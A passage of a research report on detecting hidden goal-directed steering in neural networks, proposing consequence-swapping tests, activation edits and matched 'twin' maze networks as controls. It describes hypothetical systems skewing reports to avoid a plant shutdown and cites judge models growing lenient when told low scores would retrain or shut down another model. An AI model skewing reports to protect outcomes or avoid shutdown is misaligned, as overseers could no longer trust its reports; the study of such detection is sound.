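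They also offer a simpler result that does not need the rarity argument. If the Predictor converges to the exact posterior, and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, then the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. But a real Predictor would stop short of the posterior, and the result does not establish how dangerous it could be at that point.

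## Which tests separate explanations from outcomes

Inference and steering can use the same search loop, update rule and even numbers, so an investigator has to look at what surrounds the search to tell them apart. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What the search varies | What stays fixed | What the score measures | Does the result act on the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve diagnosis | Explanations, or probabilities for them | Evidence and model | Fit to the evidence, if there is a score at all | Only if someone acts on it |
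| Transformer fitting its context | Parameters of a small model | The sequence so far | Prediction error | Only if someone acts on it |
| Planning as inference | Actions | Model of the world, assumption of a good outcome | Utility | Yes |
| Sokoban network | Routes and moves | Board and rules | Unknown for whole plans, though training rewarded results | Yes |
| Network inferring another player's route | That player's possible routes | Board and past moves | Match with the player's moves | No |
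| Critic | Forecasts of reward | The actor's rule | Squared error | Through the actor |
| Predictor trained on a fixed dataset | Explanations of the data | The dataset | Fit to the dataset | Through its readers |
| Forecaster selected on published forecasts | Forecasts | How the world reacts to them | Accuracy | Yes, it can change the outcome |
| Steering program | Reports | The crew's threshold | Whether valve A gets replaced | Yes |

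A search is over explanations only if it scores candidates for fit and no candidate can change what it is scored against. The score alone does not separate harmless systems from dangerous ones, because a forecaster scored only on accuracy still has an incentive to steer outcomes if its forecasts change them. Neither does the last column, since even an honest Predictor affects the world once someone reads its answers.

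### Tracing the score

The most direct test is to find the internal score and work out what it depends on by changing one input at a time and watching how the candidates' scores respond. If the crew's threshold moves from 0.75 to 0.9, the diagnosis program still scores valve A at 0.4 and valve B at 0.1, because it calculates both from the prior and the damp patch. In the steering program, a report of 0.8 loses its value because it no longer meets the threshold, while a report of 0.91 keeps its value.

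Tracing a search's score can show what the search is for, which a record of the search loop cannot. But the test works only if there is a score to trace. Belief propagation has none, and a one-pass policy may not have one either. A score that depends on outcomes is also not enough to justify an alarm, because even a harmless Predictor conditions on success when it is asked about a successful repair.

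The investigator also can't assume that a system pursues only its assigned task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an experiment in which a maze contained a key but no door for it to open. The language model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. An investigator who looked only for a score based on distance to the goal square would miss this attraction. The attraction may also come from a habit learned from training text in which keys usually matter, rather than from any score.

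### Changing the evidence

Another test changes the evidence and checks whether the answer follows Bayes' rule. The damp patch should raise the reported probability for valve A from 0.5 to 0.8, an equally strong sign for B should return it to 0.5, and the order of the two signs should make no difference. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) includes checks of this kind, which move a piece of evidence around in the prompt or pair it with a version that has the opposite result.

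*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared the changes in language models' log-odds with the changes implied by the models' own likelihoods. The two were positively correlated in every model, and the correlation generally rose with model size, but every model updated too little. For a Qwen model with 14.8 billion parameters, the slope was 0.48, where exact Bayesian updating would give 1. With that slope, the damp patch would raise a reported probability from 0.5 to only 0.66.

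An equally strong sign for valve B helps show whether a report of 0.66 for valve A reflects reluctance to blame A, which the 0.66 alone can't show. A system that wanted to avoid blaming A would report too low a number for A in both cases. The same model would instead report 0.34 for A after the sign for B, when the correct number is 0.2.

Imran and colleagues tested only pretrained models, without further tuning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested newer models, partly on fictional proteins and experiments that the models could not have seen in training. They supplied the prior and calculated the correct posterior from the same observations the model had. Language models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated exact posteriors where a formula existed and used code to closely approximate the posteriors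 where none did. A failure on this test may therefore mean only that the model had no chance to work out the answer.

A pass doesn't rule out goals, because an agent with goals needs accurate beliefs too. Imran and colleagues point out that a good Bayesian updater with coherent preferences comes close to an expected utility maximizer, the standard model of a goal-seeking agent. If its preferences conflict with people's, it may resist shutdown or deceive them.

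The choice of measure also matters. Suppose a steering program divides its odds on valve A by four before every report. The correct probabilities are 0.5 before the inspection and 0.8 afterwards, but the program reports 0.2 and 0.5. Its reported odds still rise by the correct factor of four, so a test that measures only updates would miss the steering.

*Martingale Score* (2025) uses a different consequence of Bayes' rule, that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update from the prior. The score measures how strongly updates depend on priors across many questions. A program that reported its priors honestly but subtracted 0.1 from every later report would show no such dependence. Comparing reports with an independently calculated posterior, as Filbry and colleagues did, would catch both programs, but it requires questions whose answers the tester can calculate.

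Investigators can also compare what a system reports with what it represents internally. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies Imran and colleagues' measure both to the beliefs a model states and to those a linear probe reads from its activations. If the probe read 0.8 for valve A but the system reported 0.7, the investigator would have reason to examine the steps between the internal representation and the report, though the probe could also be wrong.

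### Changing what the answer will cause

A third test keeps the evidence fixed and changes the effects of the answer. It resembles Kenton and colleagues' causal test, except that the network's weights stay frozen.

Suppose the system knows about the damp patch, and the tester tells it that naming valve A will shut the plant. More precisely, the chance of a shutdown will equal the probability that the system reports for A. A shutdown tomorrow has no bearing on which valve is leaking today, so honest inference still reports 0.8. A system that wants the plant running reports less. How much less depends on how it weighs the plant against accuracy. If it minimizes its expected squared error plus 0.2 times the chance of a shutdown, the cost of reporting r is, apart from a constant,

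(0.8 − r)² + 0.2r

The minimum is at r = 0.7.

A drop to 0.7 is not enough to show that the system wants anything, because some systems might become cautious when a prompt mentions a shutdown. The tester therefore also needs the reverse arrangement, where naming B shuts the plant.

| What the tester tells the system | Honest inference | Wants the plant running | Becomes cautious about A at any mention of a shutdown |
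|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about consequences | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Naming A will shut the plant | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Naming B will shut the plant | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A frozen network can respond only to consequences that it is told about or can infer, so if the tester secretly changed the plant's shutdown rules, even a system that was steering would still report 0.8. An unchanged report is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless the system knows what its answer will do. The tester can ask separately how likely a shutdown would be after a report of 0.8, but a system that suspected a test could answer correctly and still choose not to steer.

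The first row of the table has a related problem. A system that has read about similar plants may infer that naming A leads to a shutdown, and so lower its report before the tester mentions any consequences. The difference between the two arrangements is therefore a better measure than the change from the first row.

An honest predictor should also respond to consequences when they bear on the question. If someone asks whether the plant will run tomorrow, the correct answer depends on what the report will cause. Consequences can also be evidence about the valves. Suppose engineers take better care of a valve the plant depends on, which makes it half as likely to leak. If a system is told that naming A will shut the plant, it may reasonably infer that A is the critical valve. Its prior odds that A is leaking then fall from 1 to 1/2, the damp patch multiplies them by four to give 2, and the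 correct report is 0.67.

Reversing the arrangement does not solve this problem. If B is the critical valve, the correct report for A rises to 0.89. An honest system would then report 0.67 and 0.89, and a tester could easily mistake it for the steering system, which reports 0.7 and 0.9.

The test therefore needs consequences that are unrelated to whether the answer is true. The tester could toss a coin after the inspection, let the result decide which report shuts the plant, and explain all this to the system. The coin carries no information about the valves, so an honest system should give the same report however it lands.

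The coin also allows a test of one case of consequence-invariance. Bengio and colleagues describe that condition as a specification rather than a practical black-box test, because showing a violation requires a permitted relabelling that moves the relevant events. Swapping heads and tails is such a relabelling. But passing the test shows invariance only under this swap, and the system might still steer to protect something other than the plant, such as the repair budget.

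A system can also pass without being honest. Bengio and colleagues note that a predictor that always gives the same answer is consequence-invariant. In their random walk, a predictor that pulls the walk back to zero from both sides passes the left-right swap, because swapping left and right leaves zero unchanged. Similarly, a system that wanted to keep the crew undecided could report 0.5 for valve A whichever way the coin landed. Changing the evidence would expose it, because it would still report 0.5 after the damp patch.

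### What happens when language models take the test

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on language models that judge whether other models' responses are safe. They kept 1,520 responses fixed and changed one sentence in the judge's instructions. The sentence said that low scores would get the other model retrained, that low scores would get it permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it deployed to millions of users. None of this affects whether a response is harmful, so it shouldn't change an honest judge's scores.

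The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest shift was in the deployment condition, where DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, called 23.3% of subtly harmful responses unsafe, down from 33.1%. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of its 4,560 judgments under the three conditions.

Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment condition to make judges stricter. They suggest that the leniency reflects a trained tendency to avoid conflict rather than reasoning about consequences. That may be right, but a judge that wanted the other model to do well would also be lenient in all three conditions, because a good score always helps that model. The study has no condition in which a harsh verdict helps the other model. Adding one would help distinguish the two explanations, because a judge that favoured the other model should become harsher, while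 one that avoids conflict should stay lenient.

Some of the changes could also be noise, since DeepSeek-R1-32B chose its words partly at random. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a judge compared two models' answers to each prompt, and the judge's preference changed for 21.2% of prompts when the researchers reran the comparison. The two models were closely matched, so the rate is probably lower for clearer cases, but a tester needs to know the rate before interpreting any individual change.

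Wording can also have large effects. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) presented a risk through the discovery of a report instead of as background information. This changed between 48% and 80% of a selected set of borderline decisions, depending on the model, although it added no information about the risk. The valve test is less exposed to this problem if its two prompts differ only in which named valve shuts the plant.

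*BeliefScope* (2026) recommends separating the effects of evidence and social pressure by varying them independently within matched sets of questions. It also warns that an average effect near zero can hide large shifts in opposite directions. In the valve test, a system that wants the plant running reports 0.7 and 0.9, which average exactly 0.8, so the tester has to compare the two arrangements rather than pool them.

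### Editing the suspected goal

The most intrusive test is to alter a suspected goal inside the network and check whether the outputs change to serve the new one. If they do, the edited quantity at least helps to cause the behaviour, but it is difficult to show that the quantity is a goal.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and in new mazes the network sometimes goes to that corner and ignores the cheese. The researchers found 11 channels that track the cheese's location. When they set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to a high value, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze.

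They also copied all 11 channels from other mazes. This changed the most likely move at an important junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representations of a goal. But the channels track where the cheese is, so the edit may have changed a belief about the cheese's location without changing the goal, just as a mouse misled about the location would go to the wrong corner but still want cheese.

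Combining the edit with the coin toss would help to separate these possibilities. Suppose an investigator reverses a quantity that seems to represent a desire to keep the plant running. If it does represent that desire, a system that reported 0.7 when naming A would shut the plant, and 0.9 when naming B would, should now report 0.9 and 0.7. If the quantity represents a belief about valve A, both reports should move in the same direction. If it represents a contractor's goal, the system's forecasts of the contractor's behaviour should change, but its reports about the valve should change only if it relies on the contractor's word for them.

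A failed edit is hard to interpret because a network may store the same information in several places. Mini and colleagues could redirect the mouse more reliably by moving the cheese than by editing all 11 channels, which suggests they had not found every relevant circuit. A successful edit can also mislead, because they tuned the edit's strength by hand and a large enough change might produce behaviour the network would never otherwise show.

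### If agency depends on the description

All four tests would be less conclusive if a system's goals depended partly on how an observer describes it. Dennett (1981) gives a classic account of this idea in *True Believers*. An observer can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by adopting the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent and working out what it would do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just is being reliably predictable in this last way.

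Dennett responds to the objection that this makes everything an agent, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. He argues that describing the lectern this way adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew it would stay put. Saying that the valve program "wants to be accurate" has a similar weakness, at least for someone who knows that the program applies Bayes' rule.

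*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains why the stance is harder to use on language models than on animals. An observer who knows that a dog wants food can infer from its behaviour where it believes the food is. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, so several combinations may explain the same answer.

Rajcic and Søgaard add that different systems, and even different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded. The experiment seems too weak to support this. Neither task involved causing anything to happen in the world, and raw weights are hard to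 compare because networks can do the same computation with their units in a different order. The edits to the maze and Sokoban networks suggest that activations are more informative than weights.

Their objection about precision is harder to answer. They ask how anyone could distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific version of it. For example, one system might want the plant to run indefinitely and another might want it to run until the end of the year. If the tester threatens only a shutdown tomorrow, both systems will give the same reports.

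Dennett is less sceptical than Rajcic and Søgaard. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but Dennett holds that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective". Rajcic and Søgaard do accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear and apply the measures in suitable settings.

Even if the sceptics are right that no fact independent of a description makes a system an agent, a detector could still predict how a system's answers will change when their consequences change. Suppose tests at one plant show that a system shifts its reports by 0.1 in whichever direction keeps the plant running. An auditor can then predict that at a second plant, where the evidence supports 0.6, the system will report 0.5 or 0.7, depending on which direction keeps that plant running. If the system does honest inference, it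 should report 0.6 in both cases. A false alarm is then a prediction of steering that turns out to be wrong, and researchers can count such errors without agreeing on what goals, if any, the system has.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) illustrates a limit of this approach with two observers who interpret the same woman. Both interpretations predict her behaviour well over the long run, but they differ on whether she will kill herself. Dennett argues that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes her real beliefs. Two descriptions of a guardrail could similarly agree on thousands of routine reports and differ only on the one that matters in a disaster.

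*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay, also denies that there is an observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. The discussion below it raises the question of which features of a system's mechanics would let an intentional description generalize to new situations. Tracing and editing the internal score could help answer this. If an auditor finds that the plant's survival enters the score for each report, and that editing this term changes the reports, the auditor has some reason to expect the system to steer in a disaster too. Matching predictions on routine reports give much less reason to expect this.

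## Negative controls with matched iterative inference

To find out how often these tests raise false alarms, researchers have to run them on systems they know to be harmless, and the result depends on which systems they pick. An example from computer security is *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), which studies a detector for attacks that plant false entries in an AI agent's memory. The first version of the study measured false positives on sessions where an attacker had planted false entries but the agent had not leaked any data. A follow-up used 4,160 ordinary sessions with no attack, and the detector flagged 41.2% of them. It reacted to any session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending a message, which is often harmless.

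An agency detector could fail in the same way if its developers tried it only on networks that do not search.

### Random networks and other easy negatives

The simplest negative control for a test of a network's internals is a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons.

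The paper looks for similar errors in research on neural networks. In one experiment, probes tried to read from the language model BERT whether a film review was positive. The researchers repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with new random weights and calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 random copies, p cannot fall below 1/101, or about 0.01. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

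A third experiment tested whether a different model represents where places are. The researchers kept its word embeddings, the input vectors that represent words, and randomized the layers after them. A probe on the last layer still accounted for about 38% of the variation in the places' coordinates, because the embeddings carried much of the information about location.

A detector that raises alarms on random networks is clearly faulty, but passing this check proves little. A random network cannot find its way through a maze or work out which valve leaks, so a detector that raised an alarm on every network that had learned to search would still pass. The paper calls the check "a low bar" and suggests other comparisons, such as partly trained networks, shuffled labels, or new random weights in one block at a time. These all disrupt the suspect network or its data, and none replaces it with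 a competent network that has a known, harmless purpose.

Studies of planning use other contrasts. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares its plan decoder with random guessing. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which a model chooses each part of an answer only when it reaches that part. By its criteria, Gemma-2-2B improvised on a poem task where earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned ahead. But a network that infers a whole route before reporting any of it isn't improvising, so it would probably count as planning under this contrast.

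A checklist for emergent planning in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) has a similar gap, because an iterative network that infers someone else's route could meet most of its criteria. The criteria are that probes can recover future moves better than a baseline, that the plan improves with each internal step, that it grows forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and that several partial plans develop in parallel.

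### What Xu and Rivera's classifier reads

Xu and Rivera's classifier compares two groups of trained systems, which is a harder test than comparing trained systems with randomly weighted ones. The classifier's inputs differ between their experiments.

In small artificial worlds with ten states and four possible actions, hand-picked features of a policy could separate policies that were optimal for some reward from random ones. The most useful feature was whether the policy stays where it is, followed by how many other states it can reach directly. The features could not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, which is the contrast that the language-model experiment relies on.

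In a taxi game, the classifier takes as input the action that a policy chooses in each state. Xu and Rivera withheld the policies' learned values because values learned from sparse rewards tended to be much smaller, and the classifier could have used their size as a shortcut. To test whether the classifier could detect incoherent behaviour, they changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the ratings hardly changed. They concluded that the classifier was measuring something other than coherence, perhaps how often the taxi stayed put.

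For language models, the classifier reads activations from the copies of Llama 2 that received sparse or full feedback. Both groups learned to predict fixed text, so nothing they wrote affected their scores. In this report's terms, the experiment compares two kinds of predictor, and the supposedly more goal-directed kind simply received less feedback. The classifier also labelled a model trained on human preferences as sparse, with about 66% accuracy, but preference training also gives only one signal per text.

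Xu and Rivera recognize that an easy baseline can make a score uninformative. If almost any classifier can tell optimized policies from random ones, the ratings cluster near 0 and 1. They suggest a series of intermediate baselines, each a little closer to the systems of interest. A matched inference network would be one such baseline, but it would resemble a planner in its computation rather than in the sparsity of its rewards.

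### A decoy that outscored the real mechanism

*A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, published in August 2026, uses harder negative controls, although it tests for a different property. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when many specialized systems can use it. The paper looks for the part of a network that shares information in this way, by receiving signals from the specialized systems, transforming them and sending the results back.

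It plants a group of four such nodes in an artificial network of 64 nodes and adds several decoys. One decoy combines two nodes good at receiving with two good at sending, but has almost no route between the two pairs. This decoy scored 4.107 on a simple measure of how well a group can receive and send, while the planted group scored 3.074. A stricter index also requires that signals pass through the group along several distinct internal routes and reach many specialists. The decoy scored 0.245 on this index and the planted group 3.242. Because the two measures use different scales, the reversal in ranking is more informative than the decoy's drop from 4.107 to 0.245.

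Other decoys tested other parts of the index. A densely connected hub transmitted signals well, but almost entirely through one internal channel, and scored 0.668. When the researchers gradually added the missing route to the split decoy, its score rose steadily, which is good evidence that the index responds to the route itself.

The same approach would suit agency detectors. Like the split decoy, an inference network has most of the parts but lacks one connection. It has candidates, scores and refinement, but its scores do not depend on what its answers cause. An agency study should avoid one weakness of the workspace study, whose benchmark was designed around the alternatives that the index was meant to reject. The results therefore don't show how the index would handle an unfamiliar decoy.

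No published study seems to have tested an agency detector on inference networks matched to a planner, although work in another field may have used such controls under a different name. Rajcic and Søgaard used a weight classifier to compare networks with two different tasks, but neither task involved outcomes.

### Twin networks on the same mazes

A study could train two networks on the same set of mazes. One infers which route a walker took through a maze. The other plans a route and walks it to reach a reward.

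Each maze would contain footprints, which are evidence of yesterday's route, and tolls, which are charges for walking through certain squares today. Someone places the tolls after the walker has left and without regard to the footprints, so the tolls are not evidence of yesterday's route. The footprints don't affect the cost of walking today.

Suppose a maze has a north route and a south route, equally likely beforehand, and the footprints are four times as likely if the walker went north. The inference twin should give north a probability of 0.8. Now suppose the south route has a toll of ln 4, about 1.39 points, and the north route is free. A planner trained to maximize its reward plus entropy, as in Levine's formulation, should go north with probability

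1 / (1 + exp(−ln 4)) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

Designers can do this for any number of routes by setting each route's toll to the negative log of the probability of the footprints given that route. Both twins then have the same correct answer. The two kinds of marks can also conflict.

| Footprints favour | Tolls favour | Inference twin: probability of north | Planner twin: probability of north |
|---|---|---|---|
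| North | North | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| North | South | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| South | North | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| South | South | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Training should include all four cases, so that each twin learns to ignore the marks irrelevant to its task. Researchers can check this with the mazes in the middle two rows. They should then apply the detector to the networks on mazes where footprints and tolls agree, because the twins can't be told apart by their outputs there.

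A detector could still tell the networks in a pair apart just by recognizing that one responds to toll symbols. To prevent this, researchers can use dots for footprints and crosses for tolls in half the pairs, and reverse the symbols in the other half.

Some training mazes should also contain gates that open by chance. An inference network that is given the fact that the walker got out can infer that every gate on the walker's route was open. A planner can't assume the gates will open, so it has to keep each gate's probability of opening fixed and average over the possible outcomes. Training with these gates therefore favors different computations in the two networks, which training on mazes without chance events might not.

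The planner must also learn from the results of its own walks. If researchers trained it on labelled examples of the best route, it would be predicting correct answers, as networks that mark shortest paths in pictures of mazes do. The reward's position should also vary, so that the planner doesn't learn to head for one place, as the network studied by Mini and colleagues sometimes did. Three features of a maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether that network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. If a planted planner pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended, an investigator could mistake a correct detection for an error.

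Researchers should use several training methods to create the models with planted planners. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how easily interpretability methods can analyse a deliberately modified model depends strongly on how it was trained. A detector that works on planners created with one training method may be detecting the effects of that method rather than planning.

### What researchers cannot match exactly

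The twins should be as similar as possible in everything except the purpose of their search. The designers control some properties, but others emerge from training.

| Property | How closely can researchers match it? | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, size and starting weights | Exactly | The shared design |
| Number of internal steps | Exactly, if both run for a fixed number | Results for several step counts |
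| Training compute | Exactly in total, but not in what each example teaches | Compute, number of examples and type of feedback |
| Accuracy | On average, by choosing when to stop training | Differences by maze size and type of error |
| Rate of convergence | Approximately | Accuracy after each internal step |
| Ease of decoding candidate routes | Approximately | Probe scores at each layer and step |

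Matching training compute causes the most trouble. An inference network can learn from a label for every square of the recorded route, whereas a planner may receive one number at the end of a walk. The inference twin would then probably learn faster with equal compute. Worse, a classifier like Xu and Rivera's might separate the twins by how sparse their feedback was. Researchers can give the inference twin sparse feedback too, by having it propose a whole route and telling it only how well that route explains the footprints. Training a second inference network on full labels would also be sensible, because predictors are more often trained with feedback on every square.

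Matching networks on accuracy can also make them differ in other ways. If the planner needs twice as much training to reach 95%, researchers can't match both accuracy and compute in a single comparison. They could save each network at many points in training, then compare the networks once at equal accuracy and once at equal compute.

Decodability is difficult to measure. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) notes that a probe at the end of a line may find information about a coming rhyme only because the model has been attending to an earlier rhyme word, and that the model may never use that information. A powerful probe might also solve the maze itself from the information it receives. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* checks for this by varying the size of its plan decoder. A two-layer decoder often did better than a four-layer one, which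 is some evidence that the decoder wasn't doing the navigation. A twin study should run the same range of probes on both networks. It should not add a training penalty to force the probe scores to match, because that could change the mechanism under study.

The remaining differences between the planners and the inference networks may explain a detector's results. Suppose probes recover routes with an F1 score of 85% in the planners and 80% in the inference networks, and the detector's average score is 0.12 higher for the planners. Researchers can check whether, among the inference networks alone, the detector gives higher scores to those whose routes are easier to decode. If its score rises by 0.02 for each percentage point of F1, the five-point difference would account for 0.10 of the 0.12, leaving only 0.02 that agency might explain.

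This calculation assumes a linear relationship, which may not hold. A stronger check uses only pairs in which the inference network is more decodable than the planner. If the detector still scores the planner higher, decodability can't be the reason.

### Separating iteration from purpose

A planner that refines its route over many steps differs from a network that reports a walker's route in one pass in two ways: it plans instead of reporting, and it computes iteratively. Comparing only these two systems cannot show which difference set off the detector. A study therefore needs all four combinations, with planning and reporting each done both iteratively and in one pass.

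| | Explanations | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Refines an estimate of the walker's route | Refines its own route before moving |
| Single pass | Reports the walker's route at once | Chooses its own route at once |

In the bottom row, most of the searching takes place during training.

Suppose a detector gives average scores of 0.9 to the iterative planner, 0.5 to the single-pass planner, 0.6 to the iterative inference network and 0.2 to the single-pass inference network. Iteration raises the score by 0.4 for both planning and inference, while searching over outcomes raises it by only 0.3, with or without iteration. The large gap between the iterative planner and the single-pass inference network therefore comes more from iteration than from purpose. An alarm threshold of 0.55 would flag the harmless iterative inference network and miss the single-pass planner.

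How a detector should behave in the bottom row depends on what its developers want it to find. A test for run-time planning should respond only to the iterative planner, but an agency detector should respond to both, because a system can select its outputs to bring about outcomes without running a visible search each time.

An iterative network and a single-pass network can't match in both size and compute. A network that applies the same layers 30 times does about 30 times as much computation as one that applies them once. If researchers give the single-pass network 30 times as many layers, the compute matches but the number of weights doesn't. They can include one single-pass version matched on weights and another matched on compute. They should also check whether the deeper version runs an iterative algorithm from one layer to the next, as some transformers appear to do when they fit data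 in their context.

### Further controls

The inference twin represents only one way of doing inference, and a network in practice may use another. The study therefore needs controls with different mechanisms, each testing a particular false explanation for an alarm.

| Control | If it sets off the detector, the detector may be responding to |
|---|---|
| Variational inference | An objective that improves from step to step |
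| Message passing | Values that spread between squares and meet in the middle |
| Sampling | Rival candidates, with a comparison and a choice between them |
| Predictor of another agent's plans | A goal or plan that belongs to someone else |
| Inference network with disconnected output | Inference itself, since its answers have no effects |
| Random weights | The architecture, or information already present in the maze |

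If the detector flags the planners but not a control, the study has ruled out the explanation in that control's row, at least for mazes like these.

All three inference algorithms can work on the same model of the walker, a chain with one position for each moment of the walk, but a probe would still give different results for each. If the evidence favours two routes equally, message passing gives each a probability of 0.5, a sampler occasionally switches between them, and mean-field variational inference usually concentrates on one, as it did with the two valves. The variational program may therefore look the most like a planner that has chosen a route.

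Researchers should include both hand-written and trained versions of each algorithm. They can read the code of a hand-written version to confirm that it has no goal, but a detector might recognize it by its unusually tidy weights. A trained version is more like the models that researchers would actually suspect of hidden agency, but the evidence that it is harmless comes mainly from its training.

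Research on introspection offers a precedent for using a predictor of another agent's plans as a control. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) examines whether language models can tell when researchers have inserted a concept into their activations. In one control, the researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations but asked it whether a different, fictional model had received the insertion. For insertions at many layers, the model said yes about as often as when it was asked about itself. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of a general tendency to answer yes. Similarly, a maze detector that gave similar scores to a planner and to a network forecasting a planner's moves would be detecting plans regardless of whose they are.

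*From Prediction to Self* (2026) shows one way to disconnect the output. In its causal group, a small network's internal state determines its actions. In the control group, noise with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation (similarity from one moment to the next) replaces those actions, so the signals look alike but the network no longer controls anything. In the maze study, an inference network could likewise report routes while a walker moves with similar statistics but independently of the reports.

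Researchers should compare this network with an identical copy whose reports steer the walker. *Inference via Interpolation* (2024) shows that a simple controller can be enough to connect inference to movement. Its method infers the intermediate states between a start and a goal in a maze, and the controller moves towards those states. On the same input, the connected and disconnected copies have identical activations, so a detector that reads only activations must score them the same. A causal test of the whole system could reasonably give different results for the two copies. The study has to state in advance whether it is testing the network or the system that contains it.

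Detectors that edit activations also need controls for the edits. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) re-examined the claim that language models plan rhymes at a particular place in a poem. It found a single position where edits had the expected effect in all 247 measurable pairs, but edits in any other direction also had their largest effect there. Only the size of the effect was specific to the rhyme. In the maze study, researchers should therefore also make edits of the same size in unrelated directions, in both twins.

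### Keeping one kind of inference back

Developers will adjust a detector until it stops raising alarms on the controls they have. If those controls use variational inference and message passing, the detector may just learn to recognize these two algorithms and classify everything else as a planner. It would then raise no false alarms on the development controls but might flag every sampler.

The study should keep one type of inference, such as sampling, out of development. The developers should not train on it, use it to set the alarm threshold, or look at its results before they have fixed the detector. Testing on new mazes or new random starting weights is not enough, because the detector would still have been developed on the same algorithm. A hidden inference process in a real network may use a method that nobody has named, and the held-out type is the study's only evidence about how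 the detector handles types of inference that were not used to develop it.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) shows why a plausible rule needs such a test. The researchers planted wrong pathways in language models and looked for edits that produced the correct answer through them. On a task about gender, these edits looked more normal than the genuine ones, although it would be reasonable to expect them to push the network into unusual states. As a result, two detectors based on distance from normal activity did worse than chance for every model and every kind of pathway, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 where guessing gives 0.5.

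If the detector fails on the held-out samplers, the developers can use them to improve it, but they then need a different type of sampler for the next final test. They could also repeat the whole process three times, starting from scratch and holding back a different algorithm each time, to see whether the result depends on which one they held back. Missed detections need the same kind of test, so at least one way of planting a planner should also stay out of development.

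### Identical behaviour, different mechanisms

Because the symbols are swapped between pairs, an inference twin from one half of the study and a planner twin from the other half may both attend to dots and ignore crosses. In mazes without gates, they should give the same answer every time, even when dots and crosses conflict. A test that uses only these mazes and records only answers cannot distinguish them, however long it runs.

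He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, make this limit precise. They ask how many trials an experiment needs to certify a claim about how a system computes. Let D be the information that each trial provides, on average, against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. To keep the probability of certifying a false claim at or below α, an experiment that is sure to certify a true one needs on average at least

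ln(1/α) / D

trials. If D is zero, more trials don't help.

The main example concerns integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts. A network with feedback and a one-way chain give identical outputs for each input at a chosen delay, but the measure is 0.28 bits for the network and zero for the chain. Observing only inputs and outputs at that delay provides no information for telling the two apart (D = 0). Recording one internal unit as well provides about 0.18 nats per trial, so the evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, since ln 20 is about 3.0. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

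The choice of units to record also matters. In a similar network, some mechanisms with values ranging from 0 to 1.13 bits produced identical data when one unit was left unrecorded. An outside auditor who can see only some layers of a suspect network could face the same problem, and a larger sample would not solve it.

Internal recordings help distinguish the maze twins only if their mechanisms differ. If researchers matched everything, including the starting weights and every training signal, they would have two copies of one network that differed only in where their outputs go, and a detector that raised an alarm on only one of them would be wrong. This is the main reason to include the gates, which require the planner to treat chance differently from how an inference network does.

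Networks trained on the same task can also differ. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then searched each network for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer in more than 90% of cases. This set contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A difference between one planner and one inference network could easily be variation of this kind, so the study has to compare groups of networks.

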